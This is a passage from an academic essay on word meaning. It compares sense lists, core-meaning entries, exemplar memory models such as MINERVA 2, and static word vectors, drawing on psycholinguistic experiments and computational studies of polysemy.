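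A second task didn't use a dictionary. People saw two sentences containing the same word and rated how similar the word's meaning was in each, with 1,170 pairs in the second round. The ratings obeyed the triangle inequality, the rule that the distance between two points is never greater than the distance by way of a third, so two uses that are both close to a third can't be very far from each other. Amos Tversky and Itamar Gati had found that ratings of words out of context break this rule. The ratings of words in context therefore support one assumption behind vector models, that the uses of a word can be treated as points in a space, but they don't show that people represent the word itself by a single point in that space.

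How well a word's uses divide into senses also varies from word to word. Many words have uses that are hard to sort to some extent, but the uses of "pike" are easy to sort. In *Word Sense Clustering and Clusterability*, McCarthy, Apidianaki and Erk treat this as a matter of degree and measure it partly by how much people agree when rating a word's uses. Attempts to recover the senses automatically succeed only in part. In *To Word Senses and Beyond*, Liétard, Denis and Keller (2024) grouped about 53,000 uses of 1,560 nouns by their contextual vectors and compared the groups with WordNet's concepts. Their best method scored just above 0.60, where 1 is a perfect match. The shortfall may come from the method or from WordNet, but the score is high enough to suggest that the dictionary's divisions aren't arbitrary.

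### One entry for "fall"

Glasses fall on the floor, evening falls, Christmas falls on a Sunday, people fall asleep, and curls fall around someone's neck. In *Representing the Lexicon*, Zeevat, Grimm and colleagues (2017) collected 78 uses of "fall" and its counterparts in English, Dutch, French, German and Russian from dictionaries and the internet, of which 35 seemed acceptable in English. But the list doesn't explain how hearers use it. A hearer who picked one of the 35 at random would be right once in 35 times, and if she always picked the most frequent, she would never understand the others.

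Zeevat and colleagues argue that a single entry can cover all 78. It specifies that something falls, doesn't control its fall, and ends up lower on some scale than it started. The scale is physical height unless the context indicates another, such as posture, health, morality or quantity. In "The glass fell on the floor", the phrase "on the floor" shows that the scale is height. "He fell" could describe an accident or a moral lapse, and the hearer has to tell which from the surrounding conversation.

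The entry for "fall" contains more than a set of associations. Every present-day use in the languages discussed involves a lack of control. The scales are alternatives, so choosing one excludes the others. Some choices also require others, since something that falls from a physical place has to end up in a physical place. A vector averaged over all these uses would associate "fall" with rain, dates and soldiers, but its numbers don't plainly distinguish what is always present from what is one option among several. Some of that knowledge may lie in the system that interprets the vector, as with the software that finds objects in photographs.

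The proposal resembles the strong view in that speakers learn the entry from experience, by counting how often the word expresses each combination of features. No two people will have the same counts, but they can still agree about which combinations always occur, which never do and which are more likely than others. This explains how a community can share a meaning when its members have heard different uses, a question Westera and Boleda leave fairly open. But the learner must already have understood each use well enough to know which features it expressed. Zeevat and colleagues select the features by comparing languages, and think languages share most of them. A general procedure applied to neighbouring words would have to identify the features itself.

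The entry also needed adjustments. In older German, "er fiel in die Sachsen", literally "he fell into the Saxons", meant that he attacked them, so the person who falls can sometimes cause the fall. And the entry permits readings that speakers of a given language don't use, so something else has to block them.

### What the accounts predict

Hogeweg and Vicente (2020), in *On the nature of the lexicon*, call such an entry "rich" because it contains more information than any single use needs, and context selects from it. They call an entry "thin" if it contains only what the senses share, or is just a node that links to them, and context adds the rest. A word may instead have no fixed senses, with each use being a position in a continuous space. Grindrod (2024), in *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy*, calls this approach "meaning continuity", a name taken from the cognitive scientists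 Sean Trott and Benjamin Bergen. The accounts make different predictions about how easily people move from one related sense to another, and about what happens when a speaker uses a word in a new way.

| Account | What people store | Moving between related senses | A new use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sense list | A separate entry for each sense | As hard as moving between unrelated meanings | Needs a new entry |
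| Thin core | Only what the senses share | Easy, because the core stays the same | Must fit the core or change it |
| Rich core | One structured entry with material for all the senses | Easy if the senses share material or one leads naturally to the other | Combines stored material in a new way |
| Region in a space | A range of possible positions | Harder the further apart the uses are | Takes up a new position |

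A static vector doesn't match any of these exactly. Like a rich core, it draws on every kind of use, but it has no separate parts for the senses. In a continuous space, it would be one point near the middle of the word's uses.

### Moving from one sense to another

The best-known evidence that people store a word's meaning as a list of senses comes from experiments Devorah Klein and Gregory Murphy published in 2001. They showed people short phrases and asked whether each was meaningful. For example, "shredded paper" followed either "wrapping paper", which uses the same sense of "paper", or "daily paper", which uses the newspaper sense. People responded faster and more accurately when the sense stayed the same. Switching between two senses of a polysemous word hurt their performance about as much as switching between unrelated meanings of a homonym. Klein and Murphy concluded that people store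 the senses separately and that any core meaning the senses share is small.

The result may depend on which senses they chose. A newspaper and a sheet of wrapping paper have little in common beyond the material. In 2008 Ekaterini Klepousniotou, Debra Titone and Carolina Romero found that how people process a polysemous word depends on how much its senses overlap, and that closely overlapping senses behave less like separate meanings. If people stored a word's senses as a list, overlap should make no difference, because even similar senses would be separate entries.

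Other experiments also find that polysemous words and homonyms behave differently. After hearing "bank" by itself, people respond faster to both "river" and "money" for a second or two. If the context favours one meaning, the other stops having this effect within 50 to 200 milliseconds. But the related senses of a polysemous word tend to stay active and reinforce each other, according to the research that Hogeweg and Vicente survey. In a 2007 study, Klepousniotou and Shari Baum asked people to decide whether strings of letters or sounds were real words. People recognised words with several related senses faster than comparable words with only one sense, but they did not recognise homonyms any faster. This difference is hard to explain if both kinds of word have a separate entry for each meaning.

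Eye-movement studies provide similar evidence. Lyn Frazier and Keith Rayner (1990) placed the helpful context after the ambiguous word. With homonyms, readers slowed down if the context favoured the less common meaning, as if they had already committed themselves to the other one. They did not slow down in this way with words like "newspaper", whether the context favoured the object or the institution. In a 2009 review of eye-tracking studies, Steven Frisson explains this by supposing that readers first activate an underspecified meaning compatible with all the familiar senses, and settle on a more specific one only if they need to.

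This is close to the starting point Westera and Boleda have in mind. But the same reading times could arise whether readers started with a thin core that they hadn't yet added to or a rich entry that they hadn't yet selected from. Frisson and others accept that such processing evidence doesn't distinguish between these two possibilities.

There are also reasons to prefer the rich entry. Hogeweg and Vicente doubt that many words have a thin core, because a rabbit and its fur share few features, as do going to school and the school building. New uses would also keep shrinking the core. Once people speak of cutting interest rates, the core of "cut" can no longer include anything about blades. Whatever remained, if anything, would do little to explain how anyone understood the new use.

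Hogeweg tested the thin account with phrases such as "stone lion". If people combine thin meanings before filling in the details, they should never think of roaring, because stone lions don't roar. In her 2019 study, features like "roars" did become active at first, as a rich entry predicts. She looked for signs that people then suppressed these features and found none, so the later part of the process remains unclear.

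A study by Petra Schumacher (2013) suggests that, in a rich entry, it is easier to get from a drink to its container than from a container to the drink. She measured the brain's electrical activity while people processed sentences in which "beer" or "bottle" stood for either a drink or its container. The response to "beer" was the same whether someone drank the beer or put it on the table. But "John drank the whole bottle" produced an extra response, as if people had to reinterpret "bottle" as a drink. Hogeweg and Vicente suggest that people readily think of a container when someone mentions beer because a drink needs one, whereas a bottle doesn't need a drink in the same way.

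"Beer" and "bottle" are different words, so an advocate of vectors could say that they have different vectors. But John Williams found a similar asymmetry within one word in 1992. "Firm" can mean solid or strict. People responded faster to "solid" even when a sentence used "firm" to mean strict, but they didn't respond faster to "strict" when a sentence used it to mean solid. Williams tested this at delays of 250, 500 and 850 milliseconds. Distance, like the cosine, is symmetric, so it can't explain the difference. Perhaps the standing meaning of "firm" lies nearer to "solid", and moving away from that sense takes more context. This explanation is less convincing because "firm" on its own had helped people equally with both words. It seems more likely that one sense depends on the other, and a single point doesn't represent that dependence.

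### Distance and boundaries

If meanings lie in a continuous space, small differences between uses should have small effects, even when no dictionary separates those uses. Susan Brown (2008) tested this by having people respond to a word in one phrase after meeting it in another. Responses were faster and more accurate the more similar other people judged the word's two meanings to be, and the relation was linear. If a word instead had a list of separate senses, we would expect a jump in speed and accuracy between pairs of uses with different senses and pairs with the same sense.

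Jiangtian Li and Marc Joanisse (2021) trained a neural network on a large English corpus and examined its internal state each time it processed a word. The states for different uses of a polysemous word formed clusters, with intermediate cases between them, and the pattern agreed with people's judgements of how related the senses were. This shows that a general mechanism can produce sense-like structure from text without a list of senses, but it is weaker evidence that people do it in the same way.

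Trott and Bergen (2023) then tested the effects of distance between uses and boundaries between senses together. People judged whether a sentence made sense after reading another sentence with the same ambiguous word, such as "lamb", which can mean the animal or the meat. Trott and Bergen measured how far apart the two uses were with contextual vectors from a language model, and checked whether dictionaries treated them as different senses. Responses were slower when the uses were further apart. Crossing a sense boundary made a further difference even after they accounted for distance. They concluded that people have both a continuous space of meaning and distinct senses within it.

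The second part of that conclusion depends on how well the model measures distance. If it places the animal and meat senses too close together, some of the effect of real distance will look like an effect of the boundary. Still, the finding fits both Klein and Murphy's result and Brown's, which neither a plain list nor a smooth space does.

### Clusters within one abstraction

Most of the results for closely related senses fit the view that each word has a single abstract meaning. If "newspaper" has one representation that is neutral between the object and the institution, readers have nothing to revise when the context shows which is meant. Homonyms fit this view much less well. A point halfway between the two meanings of "bank" would be a poor starting point for interpreting the word, and people who hear it seem to activate both meanings and then drop one.

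Westera and Boleda could follow Hanks and say that there are two words here, each with its own abstraction. Somebody then has to separate the uses of the two words before abstracting over them, but this can be done without a list of senses. In 1995 Hinrich Schütze and Jan Pedersen gave every occurrence of a word its own vector, computed from its context, and used a program to cluster the vectors. They reported that the better-defined clusters corresponded to senses. A context could also be close to more than one cluster, which allows for cases like "very little checking power". The method is as general as those Westera and Boleda mention, so they could accept clusters within a word's abstraction and still hold that its meaning is just an abstraction over uses.

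Representing a word by several clusters of uses instead of one vector brings back the problem of choosing among abstractions. Erk, Herbelot and Chronis, in *The habitual listener*, describe a program that sorted 100 uses of the noun "fire" into five clusters. It separated cosy fires in the hearth from fires that burn down shops, although a dictionary might well put both under "flames". Another cluster, for artillery fire, is one that lexicographers would expect. But the researchers had fixed the number of clusters at five for every noun. With two clusters or ten, the program would have drawn the boundaries elsewhere, and the corpus alone doesn't determine which of these divisions, if any, speakers have in their heads.

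## Whether people store an abstraction or only past uses

The number of clusters matters only if speakers sort their memories of a word in advance. They might instead keep the individual uses and combine them whenever they hear the word. The philosopher François Recanati calls one version of this idea meaning eliminativism in his 2004 book *Literal Meaning*. The usual view is that a child abstracts a standing meaning for "cut" from the uses she has heard, then adapts it to each new occasion, such as cutting a cake or cutting the grass. But adapting the meaning restores much of the detail that abstracting it removed. Eliminativists think a hearer skips both steps and interprets the word directly from similarities between the present situation and earlier ones in which people used it.

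Most defenders of the weak view object that past uses leave something out. Eliminativists can accept that past uses are enough for interpretation, but they deny that anyone needs an abstraction over those uses.

The cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman also wanted to do without a mental dictionary. In papers from 2004 and 2009, he proposed that a word acts directly on the hearer's mental state, as a sight or a smell does. Readers of "The mechanic checked" expect something like brakes, while readers of "The journalist checked" expect something like spelling. A dictionary entry for "check" that explained this would have to include much of what we know about mechanics and journalists. Elman modelled understanding with a neural network whose internal state changes with each word of input. The network doesn't store the sentences it learned from. Training blends their effects into the strengths of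 its connections, so the model still abstracts over uses. Each word also has its own fixed connections into the network, much as in word2vec, and a defender of the strong view could call those connections the word's standing meaning.

In *A Plea for Semantic Localism*, Rayo (2011) defends a conception of language that doesn't rely on linguistic meanings. In his account, a speaker associates each word with a "grab-bag" of memories, images, facts and anecdotes, and uses common sense to pick out what suits the occasion. Rayo applies this to the puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. If speakers only have to distinguish the cases that matter in their conversation, the language need not fix the grain at which a heap stops being one. The bag can contain generalisations as well as memories of single occasions, so Rayo's view is compatible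 with several accounts of memory.

### From stored uses to an echo

Recanati and Rayo don't specify how a hearer gets from thousands of memories to one interpretation. Psychologists already had a candidate mechanism. Hintzman (1986), in *"Schema Abstraction" in a Multiple-Trace Memory Model*, describes a program called MINERVA 2, which records every experience as a separate trace, however similar it is to an earlier one. A trace is a list of features with the values +1, −1 or 0, where 0 means that the feature is undetermined. A cue, which Hintzman calls a probe, is a list of the same kind. It contacts all the traces at once, and the program returns a single "echo". For a probe $P$ and a trace $T_i$, the steps are:

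$$S_i=\frac{1}{N_i}\sum_j P_jT_{ij}\qquad A_i=S_i^{3}\qquad C_j=\sum_i A_iT_{ij}$$

$S_i$ is the similarity of trace $i$ to the probe, and $N_i$ is the number of features that are nonzero in at least one of the two. $A_i$ is how strongly the probe activates the trace. $C_j$ is the value of feature $j$ in the echo, which is the sum of that feature's values in all the traces, each weighted by its trace's activation.

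Cubing each trace's similarity to the probe lets a few close matches outweigh many poor ones. In Hintzman's example, one trace has a similarity of 0.8 and others have a similarity of 0.2. Four of the poor matches would count for as much as the good one if the similarities weren't cubed. Cubing them gives activations of 0.512 and 0.008, so it takes 64 poor matches to equal the good one.

Suppose a hearer has met "bank" three times, once with "river" and "boat", once with "money" and "loan", and once with "money" and "cheque". She now hears it with "river". For simplicity, let each trace have a 1 for every word it contains and a 0 for every other word, and let similarity be the cosine. The probe "river bank" has a similarity of 0.82 to the boat trace and 0.41 to each money trace. The cubes of these similarities are 0.54 and 0.07.

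| | "river" | "boat" | "money" | "loan" | "cheque" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the traces, taken beforehand | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Echo without the cube | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Echo with the cube | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The average leans towards money because two of the three uses do. The cube makes "boat" four times as strong as "money", when they would otherwise tie, even though no one has sorted the uses into senses.

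Hintzman thought this was a partial answer to the problem of polysemy. "Eat" has different implications for a termite, a princess and a snake, and on his account each context activates a different sample of the traces. A homonym is then an extreme case, in which the traces form separate populations and a sample rarely includes traces from both.

### What the cube adds

The comparison with the average is a little unfair, because someone who had stored averages could also use the context. She could add her vector for "river" to her vector for "bank". In fact, the echo without the cube amounts to exactly that. If activation is simply the cosine, the whole echo is

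$$C=\sum_i\frac{P\cdot T_i}{|P|\,|T_i|}\,T_i=\frac{1}{|P|}\Big(\sum_i\frac{T_iT_i^{\top}}{|T_i|}\Big)P$$

The part in large brackets doesn't involve the probe, so the hearer can compute it in advance and then forget every trace. It is a table of how often each pair of words occurred together, adjusted for the length of the traces. In the example, the row for "bank" has a 2 under "money" and a 1 under "boat", and the row for "river" has a 0 under "money" and a 1 under "boat". Adding the two rows gives 2 under both words, which is the tie in the table above. An exemplar model with linear activation is therefore an ordinary count model that does the adding when the probe arrives rather than in advance.

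So the difference must come from the nonlinearity, but cubing doesn't require separate traces either. Kelly, Mewhort and West (2017), in *The memory tesseract*, proved that MINERVA 2 is mathematically equivalent to a single composite memory, a table with four dimensions instead of two. Cubing the similarity brings in three features of a trace at a time, and the echo adds a fourth, so the memory only needs to record how often each set of four features occurred together. The table doesn't grow as experiences accumulate, but with 1,000 features it has a trillion cells, compared with a million for a table of pairs.

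Hintzman anticipated something like this, noting that a composite memory could behave much like his model if it recorded combinations of features. But he saw no principled way to decide which combinations to include. The proof by Kelly and colleagues makes the dispute about storage look more like a dispute about how much detail survives. A table of fours records that "river", "bank" and "boat" occurred together on one occasion, information that a table of pairs can lose. Kelly and colleagues also found that they could compress the larger table into one long vector and still approximate MINERVA 2. But that vector summarises a whole memory, whereas Westera and Boleda have a vector for each expression.

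The proof depends on activation being a whole-number power of similarity. It doesn't carry over to a model that excludes every trace below a cutoff, because the traces that pass can change with each probe.

### Remembered uses against averages

There is good evidence that people know more about a category than its average member. Suppose one category contains large black shapes and small white ones, and another contains large white shapes and small black ones. The average member of either is a medium-sized grey shape, so people couldn't tell the categories apart by their averages, yet they learn such categories easily. Jones (2018), in *When does abstraction occur in semantic memory*, says that research on categorisation has largely abandoned prototypes, which are single representations of a category's central tendency, in favour of exemplars. Yet most models of word meaning still store one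 prototype per word. He compares homonyms such as "bank" to the black and white shapes.

Jones asks when abstraction happens. He compares latent semantic analysis (LSA), the count model Landauer and Dumais published in 1997, with a model Peter Kwantes published in 2005. Both start from the same table of which words occur in which documents. LSA compresses the table during learning and keeps the result. Kwantes's model keeps the table itself and uses a word's row as a probe to retrieve an "echo", to which words that share the most documents with the probe contribute most. Two synonyms that never occur in the same document still get similar echoes, because they activate many of the same other words. So the same regularity can emerge at storage or at retrieval.

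In *An Instance Theory of Distributional Semantics*, Jamieson, Johns and colleagues (2018) tested whether the timing matters. Their model gives each word a random vector, so no word starts out similar to any other, and stores each document as the sum of its words' vectors. When probed with two words, the model multiplies their activations, which favours documents containing both.

Jamieson and colleagues began with an invented language of 12 words and 24 possible sentences, in which "break" could mean "stop" (as in braking a car), "smash" or "report". When all the sentences were equally common in a corpus of 20,000, both the instance model and LSA found the right meaning from context. The researchers then made two thirds of the sentences about vehicles. The instance model still placed "break" near "smash" when it appeared with "plate", but LSA could no longer separate the rarer meanings in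 context. Without context, LSA even placed "break" further from "stop", its most common meaning, than from "smash" or "report".

They also used a large collection of educational texts to simulate a 1976 experiment in which people recognised "money" faster after "save" and "bank" than after "river" and "bank". Both models reproduced the overall effect, but when Jamieson and colleagues looked separately at homonyms without a strongly dominant meaning, only the instance model reproduced it. The journal version, *An Instance Theory of Semantic Memory* (2018), was corrected in July 2019 because of an error in its last figure. The conclusions about the instance model still hold, but those about LSA and another vector model do not. The figure probably shows the test on real homonyms. If so, the remaining evidence against LSA comes mainly from a language of 12 words.

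Erk and Padó (2010) tested an exemplar-based program on ordinary English in *Exemplar-Based Models for Word Meaning In Context*. They used 2,000 sentences, and people had suggested substitutes for one word in each. For a fire extinguisher that must be "returned for recharging", people suggested "bring back", and for "We return to the young woman", they suggested "come back". The program had to rank the candidate substitutes for each sentence. Its exemplars were sentences from the British National Corpus, each reduced to a list of its content words.

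On a scale where 100 is a perfect ranking, random guessing scored 28.5. Comparing the sentence with all the past uses of each candidate scored 35.7, and comparing it with only the closest 10% scored 38.6. Every proportion tested from 10% to 90% scored higher than using all of them.

This is good evidence that selecting relevant uses helps, but it fits eliminativism less well than it seems to. The best version used only the sentence and past uses of "bring back", "come back" and the other candidates, not past uses of "return" itself. When Erk and Padó instead selected among past uses of the target word, the score rose only from 34.6 to 36.2. Selecting on both sides gave 38.2, below the best version's score, although it did help with verbs. The program also averaged the exemplars it selected.

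A poor result for averages also doesn't rule out other stored abstractions. *Lexical Consensus* (2026) describes artificial agents that learn words for categories and must then pick a valid instance from a set of candidates. Remembered examples did slightly better than an average, by 0.032 even for the most straightforward categories. But in the harder tests, simple trained classifiers often beat both. Such a classifier learns a boundary from the examples and can then discard them, so it is as much a stored abstraction as an average. It also resembles the classifiers that Emerson proposed as word meanings.

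### Generalising, and the cost of remembering

If people stored only past uses, they might be unable to deal with anything new. Experiments by Michael Posner and Steven Keele from 1968 onwards seemed to confirm this worry. People learned to sort patterns of dots into categories without knowing that each pattern was a distortion of a hidden prototype. Afterwards they classified the prototype, which they had never seen, better than other new patterns. Their memory of the studied patterns also faded faster than their ability to classify the prototype. Many psychologists concluded that people had abstracted the prototype and stored it.

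MINERVA 2 reproduces these results without storing a prototype. The prototype resembles every trace in its category, so it still gets a strong response after each trace has lost some features. The response to a studied pattern depends much more on that pattern's own trace. Hintzman allowed that people can also store abstractions, since someone who reflects on an echo has a new experience, which leaves a trace. But he thought this was rare, and that such a trace would mostly help with similar acts of reflection, such as defining a word.

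Ambridge (2019), in *Against stored abstractions*, extended the idea to all of children's language, from speech sounds and word meanings to sentence patterns. On his account, children deal with forms they have never heard by analogy with many stored exemplars, each weighted by its similarity to the new form for the task at hand. The journal published a set of commentaries, and most of the objections concerned grammar. A child who has heard "my neighbour's cat" can go on to say "my neighbour's cat's tail". In both phrases one possessor sits inside another, but a learner has to recognise that structure before she can draw the analogy.

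Another objection draws on priming, the tendency to reuse a sentence structure one has just encountered. The commentary *An exemplar model should be able to explain all syntactic priming phenomena* points out that priming occurs in people with amnesia and also between languages, where the sentences share no words, and concludes that abstract structures explain this more simply. Schuler, Kodner and Caplan (2020) accept that brains and machines can store exemplars, but hold that forming categories and storing abstractions is fundamental to what they do. MacWhinney (2020), in *The role of competition and timeframes*, thinks stored exemplars compete with emergent patterns that make retrieval more efficient. Retrieval has to be fast because a listener has only a fraction of a second before the next word arrives.

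In his reply, *Abstractions made of exemplars* (2020), Ambridge largely conceded the point, agreeing that the choice between exemplars and abstractions is "something of a false dichotomy". He still held that we store the exemplars we hear, but now allowed abstractions made out of them. *Exemplar-learning and schematization in a usage-based account of syntactic acquisition* had earlier made a similar proposal, that learners retain exemplars and lasting schemas gradually emerge from them. Neither the puzzle about possessors nor the evidence from priming directly concerns word meanings, so an eliminativist about words could accept stored abstractions in grammar, but she would then have to explain why we store abstractions for grammar and not for words.

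The amount of storage exemplar models need is a weaker objection to them than it seems. Jones grants that they need a great deal of memory and are slow to answer, which makes them impractical for a search engine. But a computer usually works through the exemplars one by one, while a brain might activate them all in parallel. He also describes a neural model by Gregory Ashby and Luke Rosedahl that behaves exactly like a classic exemplar model but works by changing connections between neurons and doesn't strictly store exemplars. As with the four-dimensional table, a system may act as if it stores separate memories without containing any.

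More direct studies of memory provide evidence against a single store. *Information and Processes Underlying Semantic and Episodic Memory* reports a study in which 453 people each did five tasks. Four tested memory for words they had studied, and in the fifth they judged whether a string of letters was a word. The processes behind recognising words were largely separate from those behind remembering episodes. This counts against the idea that people recognise a word by consulting their memories of hearing it, but it isn't decisive against eliminativism about meaning, because people can recognise a word without thinking much about what it means. There are also models, such as *GENESIS* (2025), in which remembering an episode requires the semantic system, so a store of episodes couldn't replace that system.

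Simulations of learning are unlikely to settle the matter. *Exemplars in Disguise* (2026) describes simulated learners that reproduce a pattern some researchers had taken as a sign that learners form abstract verb classes first. These learners, which the paper calls pure memorisers, have no verb classes, and nothing they learn about one verb affects what they learn about another. But each learner estimates a distribution for every verb from all its observations of that verb, which is an abstraction over the verb's uses. A learner can therefore count as an exemplar model because it has no verb classes, and still have, for each verb, the abstraction that Westera and Boleda call its meaning.

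### Abstracting on demand

Even if people store only past uses, someone asked without context what "bank" means could still produce an abstraction. In the example with three traces, probing with "bank" alone activates all of them equally, so the echo is proportional to their average. The hearer can therefore produce the strong view's abstraction whenever she wants, without having stored it.

Westera and Boleda could say that this is enough, since they treat a concept as an ability. On this reading, the meaning of "bank" is a disposition to produce suitable interpretations, and it doesn't matter whether that disposition depends on a vector or on many memories.

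But expression meaning was supposed to be the starting point for interpretation, and the average does not play that role. A hearer who meets "bank" next to "river" goes straight from the probe to an echo about boats, without computing the average or needing it. If anything serves as her starting point, it is the whole collection of traces, which keeps the particulars that an abstraction is meant to drop.

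A defender might widen the notion of abstraction to include the collection together with the procedure for using it. That would save the strong view from this objection, but the view would then amount to something that almost anyone who thinks people learn words from experience already believes. They believe that past uses produce something in the learner's memory that enables her to understand new ones. The view is interesting only if it is more specific about what that something is, as Westera and Boleda are when they propose a vector.

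Eliminativists also have to explain how people understand each other when no two people remember the same conversations. According to Grindrod, Herman Cappelen and Ernest Lepore argued that communication would be impossible if radical contextualism, the view that the interpretation of every sentence varies with context, were true. Grindrod doesn't think the radical contextualism of transformers is enough to refute this argument, since he finds a standing meaning in those models too. For ordinary words, an eliminativist can answer that two people who have heard thousands of uses from the same community will retrieve much the same echo in the same situation. This answer explains communication by what the uses have in common, which is what an abstraction over them would record, but it doesn't require either person to have stored that abstraction.

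## What one vector per word keeps and loses

An average over a word's uses can be its meaning only if it keeps enough information about those uses. This is true whether people store the average or work it out when asked what the word means. Since the 1990s, researchers have checked what the average keeps by comparing static word vectors with what people know about words.

In 1997, Thomas Landauer and Susan Dumais tested LSA, their count model, on the synonym questions from TOEFL, an English exam for foreign students. Each question asks which of four words is closest in meaning to a given word, and LSA chose the one with the highest cosine. It got about 64% right, roughly the average for applicants to American colleges from non-English-speaking countries. *Concepts and properties in word spaces* (Baroni and Lenci, 2008) reports 91.3% for a model that uses the same algebra but counts neighbours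 within five words instead of whole documents.

Matching people's similarity ratings is harder than answering synonym questions, which only require a program to rank one word above three others. People score a few hundred pairs of words, and researchers compute the correlation between the average scores and the cosines of the word vectors. The correlations are often high, but it isn't always clear what people were rating. "Dog" and "horse" are similar because both are animals, while "horse" and "saddle" are related but not similar. WordSim-353, a popular collection of ratings, mixed both kinds of pair until other researchers split it into a similarity part and a relatedness part. SimLex-999, a later collection, focuses on similarity, and vectors generally do worse on it.

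*Functional Distributional Semantics* (2016) reports that every vector model tested had some success with the relatedness pairs. The only model that failed on them, with a correlation of 0.01, uses classifiers like Emerson's instead of vectors. That failure is desirable in a model meant to measure similarity, because words can be related without being similar.

Opposites cause similar trouble. "Hot" and "cold" both occur before "water", "weather" and "tea", so a program that places words by their contexts will put them close together. A hearer who knew only that the two words were close could not tell that they are opposites. Similarly, Boleda's list of neighbours for "man" begins with "woman".

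The ratings are also flawed, because the second word in each pair supplies a context. Someone who rates "bank" beside "money" thinks of the financial meaning, and someone who rates it beside "river" thinks of the other, but the cosine uses the same vector for "bank" both times. The cosine also reduces several hundred numbers to one and may lose much of what the vectors contain, so a poor cosine doesn't show that the vectors lack a distinction.

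### Putting animals on a scale

Dolphins and alligators are similar in size but not in how dangerous they are, and a single cosine can't reflect both facts. Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*, got separate answers from the same vectors. To build a scale of size, they took three words for big things ("large", "big" and "huge") and three for small ones ("small", "little" and "tiny"). They subtracted the vector of each small word from the vector of each big word and averaged the nine differences:

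$$d_{\text{size}}=\frac{1}{9}\sum_{b}\sum_{s}(v_b-v_s)$$

Here $b$ runs over the big words and $s$ over the small ones. The result is a direction in the space, and the product $v_{\text{horse}}\cdot d_{\text{size}}$ gives the position of "horse" along it. A second direction, from "safe" to "dangerous", gives a scale of danger. Horses and tigers can be close together on the size scale but far apart on the danger scale.

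Multiplying a vector by the difference between two word vectors is the same as multiplying it by each one and subtracting the results. The score for "horse" is therefore how well its vector matches the big words minus how well it matches the small ones. The subtraction is essential because "large" and "small" share most of their contexts, and subtracting one from the other cancels what they share. When Grand and colleagues used only one end of each scale, the median correlation with people's ratings was 0.06. So although opposites have a high cosine similarity, the small difference between their vectors contains usable information about what makes them opposites.

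The main study matched nine categories, such as animals, sports and first names, with suitable features to make 52 pairings. For each pairing, about 25 people rated the category's members on the feature. The word vectors came from GloVe, a model that fits vectors to co-occurrence counts, trained on 42 billion words of web text. The median correlation between the projections and the ratings was 0.47. In the median pairing, the projection put two category members in the same order as people did 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adjusting for disagreement among the raters raises the median correlation to 0.52, which means the projections captured about 27% of the variation they could have captured.

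Results varied widely around the median. The score was 0.94 for first names by gender, but −0.15 for cities by cost and −0.12 for professions by whether people do them indoors, so the vectors were no help on the last two scales. Disagreement among people does not alone explain the failures.

Grand and colleagues tested whether the successes depend on easy cases such as whales and mice, which texts often call big and small. They removed the ten most extreme items from each of the 32 pairings with clearly significant results. The median correlation fell from 0.61 to 0.47, but people's ratings of the remaining items were also less consistent, and the two declines did not differ significantly.

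These results favor the strong view more than a high score on similarity ratings would. A starting point for interpretation has to support different comparisons on different occasions, and here one fixed vector does so, with the occasion supplying the scale. How well it works varies widely, though, and a hearer would have to rely on something else to compare cities by price.

### Wheels and yellow bananas

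Baroni and Lenci compared four sources of properties for 44 nouns to see which properties of things are missing from text-based models. The nouns named birds, land animals, fruits, vegetables, vehicles and tools. Two of the sources came from people. In one, 30 people listed features of each thing. The other used an online game in which two players see the same picture and score points when they type the same word.

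The other two sources came from text. One was the model that scored 91.3% on the synonym test; here, a word's nearest neighbours were treated as its properties. The other, StruDEL, ranks words higher when many different phrases connect them to the noun. "Year of the tiger" is frequent, but it is the only phrase that links "year" and "tiger". "Tail" and "tiger" occur together in "tail of the tiger", "tigers with tails" and several other phrases, so StruDEL ranks "tail" higher.

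| Source | Top five results for "car" |
|---|---|
| People's lists | used for transportation, has wheels, has 4 wheels, has doors, has an engine |
| Picture game | wheel, road, truck, wheels, race |
| Nearest neighbours | van, driver, vehicle, park, motorist |
| StruDEL | drive, driver, park, road, garage |

Both text-based models almost completely missed the parts of things, such as a car's wheels, and their surface properties, such as the yellow of a banana. A model can therefore do very well on synonyms and still have no car parts among its neighbours for "car". The nearest neighbours also mostly left out what things are for and how they behave, but StruDEL found these properties, so the information was in the texts. StruDEL's mix of properties was closer to people's lists than to the other model's neighbours.

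Parts and colours probably fare badly because people seldom mention what everyone can see. But nearest neighbours are a poor test of whether a vector contains a property. "Dog" and "tail" don't occur in the same narrow contexts, because tails don't bark or fetch sticks. "Tail" would be some distance from "dog" even if the vector for "dog" recorded everything people write about dogs' tails. Baroni and Lenci acknowledge that defenders of such models could object to this test.

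*Firearms and Tigers are Dangerous, Kitchen Knives and Zebras are Not* (2018) objects more generally to tests that compare whole vectors. It also criticises analogy tests, in which a program completes patterns such as "man is to woman as king is to ...". These tests assume that a property shifts every vector in the same direction, but there is no reason to expect this of properties such as being made of wood or plastic. The paper proposes testing for each property directly.

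Direct tests suggest that word vectors lose less information about visible properties than their nearest neighbours indicate. The projections, for example, recovered the sizes of animals. But programs trained to predict a thing's properties from its vector are far better at predicting categories, such as that an apple is a fruit, than attributes, such as that it is red.

How much this matters depends on what hearers need from the word. Someone who hears that a friend has painted her kitchen "banana" has to think of yellow. But Westera and Boleda allow hearers to use general knowledge, so a vector that doesn't encode the colour could still be a sufficient starting point if it makes the hearer think of bananas.

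### A mixture of senses

Static vectors also have to combine the different senses of a word. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, found that they do this in a surprisingly orderly way. Suppose someone went through the corpus and labelled each "tie" as the garment, the drawn match or the act of fastening, and a program then computed a vector for each label. The ordinary vector for "tie" would be close to a weighted sum of the three:

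$$v_{\text{tie}}\approx\alpha_1v_{\text{tie1}}+\alpha_2v_{\text{tie2}}+\alpha_3v_{\text{tie3}}$$

This is unexpected because word2vec and GloVe don't simply add up contexts. Arora and colleagues explain it with a mathematical model of how text is generated. In the model, the topic varies through the text, and words whose vectors are close to the current topic's vector are more likely to appear. They derive from this a way to compute a word's vector by averaging the vectors of the words in each passage where it occurs, averaging the results over all those passages, and applying a linear correction that is the same for every word.

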